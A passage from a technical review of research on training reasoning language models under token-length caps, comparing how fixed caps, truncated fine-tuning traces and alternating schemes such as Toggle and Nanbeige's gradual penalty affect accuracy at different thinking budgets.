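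Zavidnyi and colleagues call this effect budget internalization. Above the training cap, the original model keeps writing more and improving, while the trained model's length and accuracy level off. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained the models on 15,000 computer-generated puzzles of 104 kinds instead of mathematics problems, then tested them on AIME. With a 4k cap, Qwen gained 31.1 points at 4k tokens and lost 25.0 at 64k. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its 2k cap but still lost 10.6 at 16k, so a model can lose accuracy at large budgets without gaining much at small ones.

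### Finishing in time explains part of the gain

The original models do badly at small budgets mostly because they don't finish. At 8k tokens, 95% of Qwen3.5-4B's AIME responses had no final answer and scored zero, compared with about a third after training with the 8k cap. A model could therefore score higher after training just by learning to stop sooner, without reasoning any better.

When software makes the original model answer after 8k thinking tokens, its AIME score rises to 21.7%, which closes about a third of the gap to the trained model's average of 50.2%. The rest must come from better use of the first 8k tokens. On GPQA Diamond, forcing answers raises the original model's score to 66.8%, which closes about 85% of the gap to the trained model's 73.1%. By this rough measure, training with a cap teaches a useful skill on AIME, but on GPQA a developer could get most of the benefit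 at an 8k budget without any training.

### What causes the loss at large budgets

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the 8k training of Qwen3.5-4B several times, changing one thing each time. The table shows AIME accuracy at four test budgets.

| Training | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard run on DeepScaleR | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
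| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Unfinished rollouts ignored | 38.3% | 56.8% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty near the cap | 44.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced answers for unfinished rollouts | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Different length normalization | 48.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
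| Weak anchor to the original model | 47.1% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Strong anchor to the original model | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |

Each variant was trained only once, and most of these scores have a margin of error of around ten points because AIME problems differ so much in difficulty. Gaps of two or three points between variants are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

How much accuracy the model loses depends heavily on the difficulty of the training problems. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B hit the 8k-token cap on 24% of its responses to GSM8K, 79% to DeepScaleR and 99% to Nemotron-RL-Math-v2. Responses cut off by the cap score zero, so harder problems penalize long reasoning more often. Training on GSM8K lowered accuracy at 64k by only 6.8 points, and the resulting model was more accurate than the original at every budget from 4k to 32k. But the original model already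 solves 92% of GSM8K when it has enough tokens, so this training may also have done less damage because the model had less to learn.

The score given to unfinished rollouts also affects accuracy. Ignoring them in training recovered only about three points at 64k. This makes sense because training can still reinforce only solutions that fit within 8k tokens, so a correct 20k-token solution is never rewarded. Adding a penalty that grew over the last 512 tokens before the cap lowered accuracy at 64k further, to 50.0%.

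Forcing an answer from each unfinished rollout during training nearly removed the loss, because a long trace could now earn the full reward if the model answered correctly from it. It also removed the gain at 8k, since the model had little reason to finish sooner. That comparison is slightly unfair because the tests did not force answers, so the model scored zero whenever it ran over. It might have shown some gain at 8k if the tests had also forced answers.

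Length normalization was not the cause, although it was a plausible one. Ordinary GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each response, so each token in a correct response of 2,000 tokens counts four times as much as one in a correct response of 8,000. This favors short correct responses. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that divides by a fixed number instead, produced almost the same curve as the standard run.

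The last two rows add a penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities. The weak penalty changed little. With the strong penalty, which was ten times as large, the model scored 18 points lower than the standard run at 8k but 13.6 points higher at 64k. At 32k it scored 4 points higher than the original model. For a developer whose users usually have 16k to 32k tokens, it may be a better model than the standard run, although its accuracy at 64k is still 8.6 points below the original's.

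### Naturally short traces and cut traces

Supervised fine-tuning can cause the same loss, depending on how the short examples were produced. Zavidnyi and colleagues built two sets of training data from Qwen3.5-4B's own correct responses. The first contained responses that ended on their own within 4k tokens. For the second, they took responses that ran past 4k, cut the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer, and kept only the examples whose answer was correct. Both training runs used the same settings and number of steps.

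| Training data | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Traces that ended naturally | 0.3% | 7.8% | 30.3% | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| Traces cut at 4,096 tokens | 7.1% | 18.5% | 26.1% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

After training on naturally short traces, the model could still use a large budget. Training on cut traces of similar length, with equally correct answers, lowered its score by 38.4 points at 64k, a larger drop than reinforcement learning caused. The model trained on cut traces was already behind the original at 16k.

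Training on naturally short traces can teach a model to stop once it has an answer, because those traces end when the problem is solved. Training on truncated traces teaches it to stop after about 4k tokens, whether or not it has solved the problem.

The result with natural traces may look good only because training on them changes the model very little. These traces come from problems that the model already solves briefly. The scores at 4k and 8k did not improve, which supports this explanation. The two sets also contain different problems, since the cut traces come from problems on which the model had gone past 4k. A cleaner test would pair each cut trace with a complete short solution to the same problem.

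### Would a mode label prevent the damage?

The cut examples resemble ThinkDial's low and medium data, but ThinkDial's prompts named the mode, and its data also included complete traces for the same training problems under the high label. Zavidnyi and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but they suggest that stating the budget may reduce the problem, because the model could then treat a short limit as applying only to some prompts.

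ThinkDial's results partly support this. Its high mode stayed accurate after training on cut traces, although the ordinary traces in the mixture and the accuracy-only phase of reinforcement learning probably helped. But the labels did not keep the modes entirely separate. Training on too many mode examples weakened high mode as well, which looks like a milder form of the same damage.

The label also has to vary during training, because training with a constant budget sentence shortened Qwen3.5-4B's responses even when the prompt left the sentence out. The model is supposed to stop early in low mode, so for a recipe like ThinkDial's, the risk of unwanted shortening is mainly in high mode and in prompts that name no mode.

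NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra should be safer, because masking the inserted end marker keeps the model from learning to cut its own reasoning short. Training on cut traces does not always shorten a model's reasoning, and in the first Hermes 4 experiment it mostly made the reasoning longer. The effect probably depends on how the length of the cut trace compares with the length the model would write anyway.

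The missing experiment would repeat the fine-tuning on cut traces with a low label, add complete traces with a high label, and test the high setting at 64k tokens. It would take fairly little compute.

### Smaller losses in science and programming

The mathematics-trained models lost much less accuracy on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench than on AIME. The table shows the difference between each model's accuracy and the original model's at the largest budget. For GPQA and LiveCodeBench, that budget is 64k tokens for Qwen and Nemotron and 16k for Gemma, and each figure comes from a single training run.

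| Model and training cap | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4k | −9.1 points | −9.0 points |
| Qwen, 8k | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemma, 1k | −1.0 | −8.2 |
| Gemma, 2k | −1.3 | −5.1 |
| Nemotron, 1k | +1.0 | −9.0 |
| Nemotron, 2k | +4.0 | −4.2 |

Doubling the cap reduced the accuracy loss on programming for every model. The caps also shortened responses. With the 8k cap, Qwen averaged 4.6k tokens instead of 11.2k on GPQA, and 8.3k instead of 38.3k on LiveCodeBench. If a developer mainly serves questions like these, using a half to three quarters fewer tokens is worth losing one or two points of accuracy.

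Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tests often need shorter reasoning than AIME, and that the original model therefore spends many of its tokens on needless checking. That seems right for GPQA, where nearly all of the original model's responses finished within 32k tokens.

With forced answers, the original Qwen model scores 54.3% on LiveCodeBench at 64k tokens, almost 11 points above the 43.4% of the version trained with the 8k cap. An ordinary test may therefore understate how much programming ability the training removed, because the original model often runs out of tokens before it answers.

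### When a short cap does less harm

Other teams have trained under an 8K cap with much milder effects. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The first training stage, capped at 8K tokens, shortened the model's average response on AIME 2024 from about 12.5K tokens to 5.4K, but its accuracy with 32K tokens available stayed about the same. When the developers later raised the cap, response length and accuracy both rose.

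At the start of training, the length cap cut off about 40% of the responses. Over the first 100 steps, the overall score rose mainly because more responses finished, while accuracy among the finished ones fell sharply. That accuracy began to improve only after those 100 steps.

Skywork's developers also compared this staged training, which moved from an 8K to a 16K cap at step 540, with a run that used a 16K cap from the beginning. Both runs reached about 60% on AIME 2024, so at least for this model, starting with a short cap did not lower its final accuracy on that benchmark. The staged run took around 100 fewer hours to train over 1,000 steps.

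Two related models did lose accuracy at first. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that accuracy fell under an 8K cap, then gradually recovered after roughly 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When the developers raised the cap to 16K, the average response grew from 4K to about 6.5K tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the 8K stage lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the model then improved faster at 16K than a version that had skipped the 8K stage. The developers think the 8K stage taught the model to reason concisely, which left more room for harder problems later.

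These results are consistent with budget internalization but suggest that it is partly reversible. Zavidnyi and colleagues ended their runs after 300 steps and never raised the cap. They may have stopped during a dip like the one from which the AceReason model recovered, although steps are not directly comparable across projects. Their cap was also tighter relative to the model's usual response length, since it would have cut off 79% of Qwen3.5-4B's responses to the DeepScaleR problems.

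The starting model probably matters too. Skywork's starting model had learned to reason only by imitating DeepSeek-R1. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) examines a smaller model from the same family and finds that accuracy falls when responses become very long, even with 64K tokens available. Most responses that ran past 32K also ran past 64K, so a larger limit would not have helped them. Shortening such a model's output first removes tokens that weren't improving its answers. Qwen3.5-4B had much more useful reasoning to lose, since its accuracy more than doubled between 16K and 64K tokens.

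### Toggle: alternating capped and uncapped training

Large models can have the same problem. Moonshot calls it "length-overfitting" in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the trillion-parameter model that preceded Kimi K3. Models trained under rigid budgets often kept their reasoning short on complex problems even when they were allowed more tokens. Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, switches between two rewards every m training steps.

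Capped phase: reward = correctness if length ≤ budget or group accuracy < λ, otherwise 0

Free phase: reward = correctness

Group accuracy is the share of a problem's current rollouts that are correct. The budget does not apply until group accuracy reaches the threshold λ, so the model isn't pushed to be brief on a problem it cannot yet solve reliably. Each problem has its own budget, a chosen percentile of the lengths of its correct responses. Moonshot measures this percentile once, at the start of training. A budget that followed the model's latest responses would shrink along with them, as the limits in e1 do.

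In the free phase, rollouts can run to the normal maximum length, and long correct solutions earn the full reward again. The model therefore gets a regular signal that long reasoning can succeed, which was missing from the fixed-cap experiments. Both phases train the same weights, and Raschka points out that the finished model has no setting for choosing between the two behaviors. Toggle therefore shortens the default reasoning but does not give users a thinking budget.

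Moonshot tested the method on Kimi K2 Thinking. Output length fell by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on scores. Repeated verification and mechanical calculation became much less common in the traces. When trained only on mathematics and programming, the model also used fewer tokens on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and its scores on them fell only marginally.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the alternation itself preserved accuracy. Toggle shortened responses by little more than a quarter, while the 8k cap shortened Qwen3.5-4B's AIME responses by 77%. A milder fixed budget might have preserved accuracy as well as Toggle did. To separate the two explanations, Moonshot would have to train a model with a fixed budget that saves as many tokens as Toggle, then test both models over a range of limits.

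The finished Kimi K2.5 is more accurate than K2 Thinking and usually uses fewer tokens. On AIME 2025 it scored 96.1% with 25k tokens, compared with 94.5% with 30k for K2 Thinking. On LiveCodeBench it scored 85.0% with 18k, compared with 82.6% with 25k. But on GPQA Diamond it used slightly more tokens, 14k instead of 13k. K2.5 also had much more pretraining, so these differences can't all be attributed to Toggle.

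### Nanbeige4.2's gradual penalty

The Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin uses a similar idea in a much smaller model, which it describes in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026). Its developers also give each problem a fixed budget and alternate between constrained and free phases. They set the budget at the median length of correct responses from earlier versions of the model, so about half of those responses would have been over it. In the constrained phase, a response of length L gets this reward:

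reward = task reward − α × p × clip((L − budget) / (maximum length − budget), 0, 1)

Here p is the share of the problem's current rollouts that are fully correct, and α sets the largest possible deduction. The full deduction for excess length applies to a problem the model always solves, and a tenth of it applies to a problem the model solves a tenth of the time.

The table compares the two methods on correct responses, with a budget of 12,000 tokens, a maximum of 60,000, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. These values are only illustrative.

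| Share of rollouts correct | Length | Toggle, capped phase | Nanbeige, constrained phase | Either method, free phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13,200 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 80% | 36,000 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 20% | 36,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

In its capped phase, Toggle can give a correct response that runs 10% over its budget the same score as a wrong one, though never a lower score. Nanbeige's formula barely lowers the reward for such a response. As long as α is below 1 and the task reward is either 1 or 0, its gradual penalty leaves every correct response with a higher score than any wrong one, which should make the model less likely to learn to guess as it nears its budget.

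The developers report higher accuracy with fewer tokens on six benchmarks after all stages of reinforcement learning, but they do not isolate the effect of the length penalty. Much of the saving came from a stage before the penalty, which rewarded well-formed responses without repetition. That stage cut the average LiveCodeBench response from 25,905 tokens to 15,182 and raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.1%. The finished model scores 72.5% on that benchmark.
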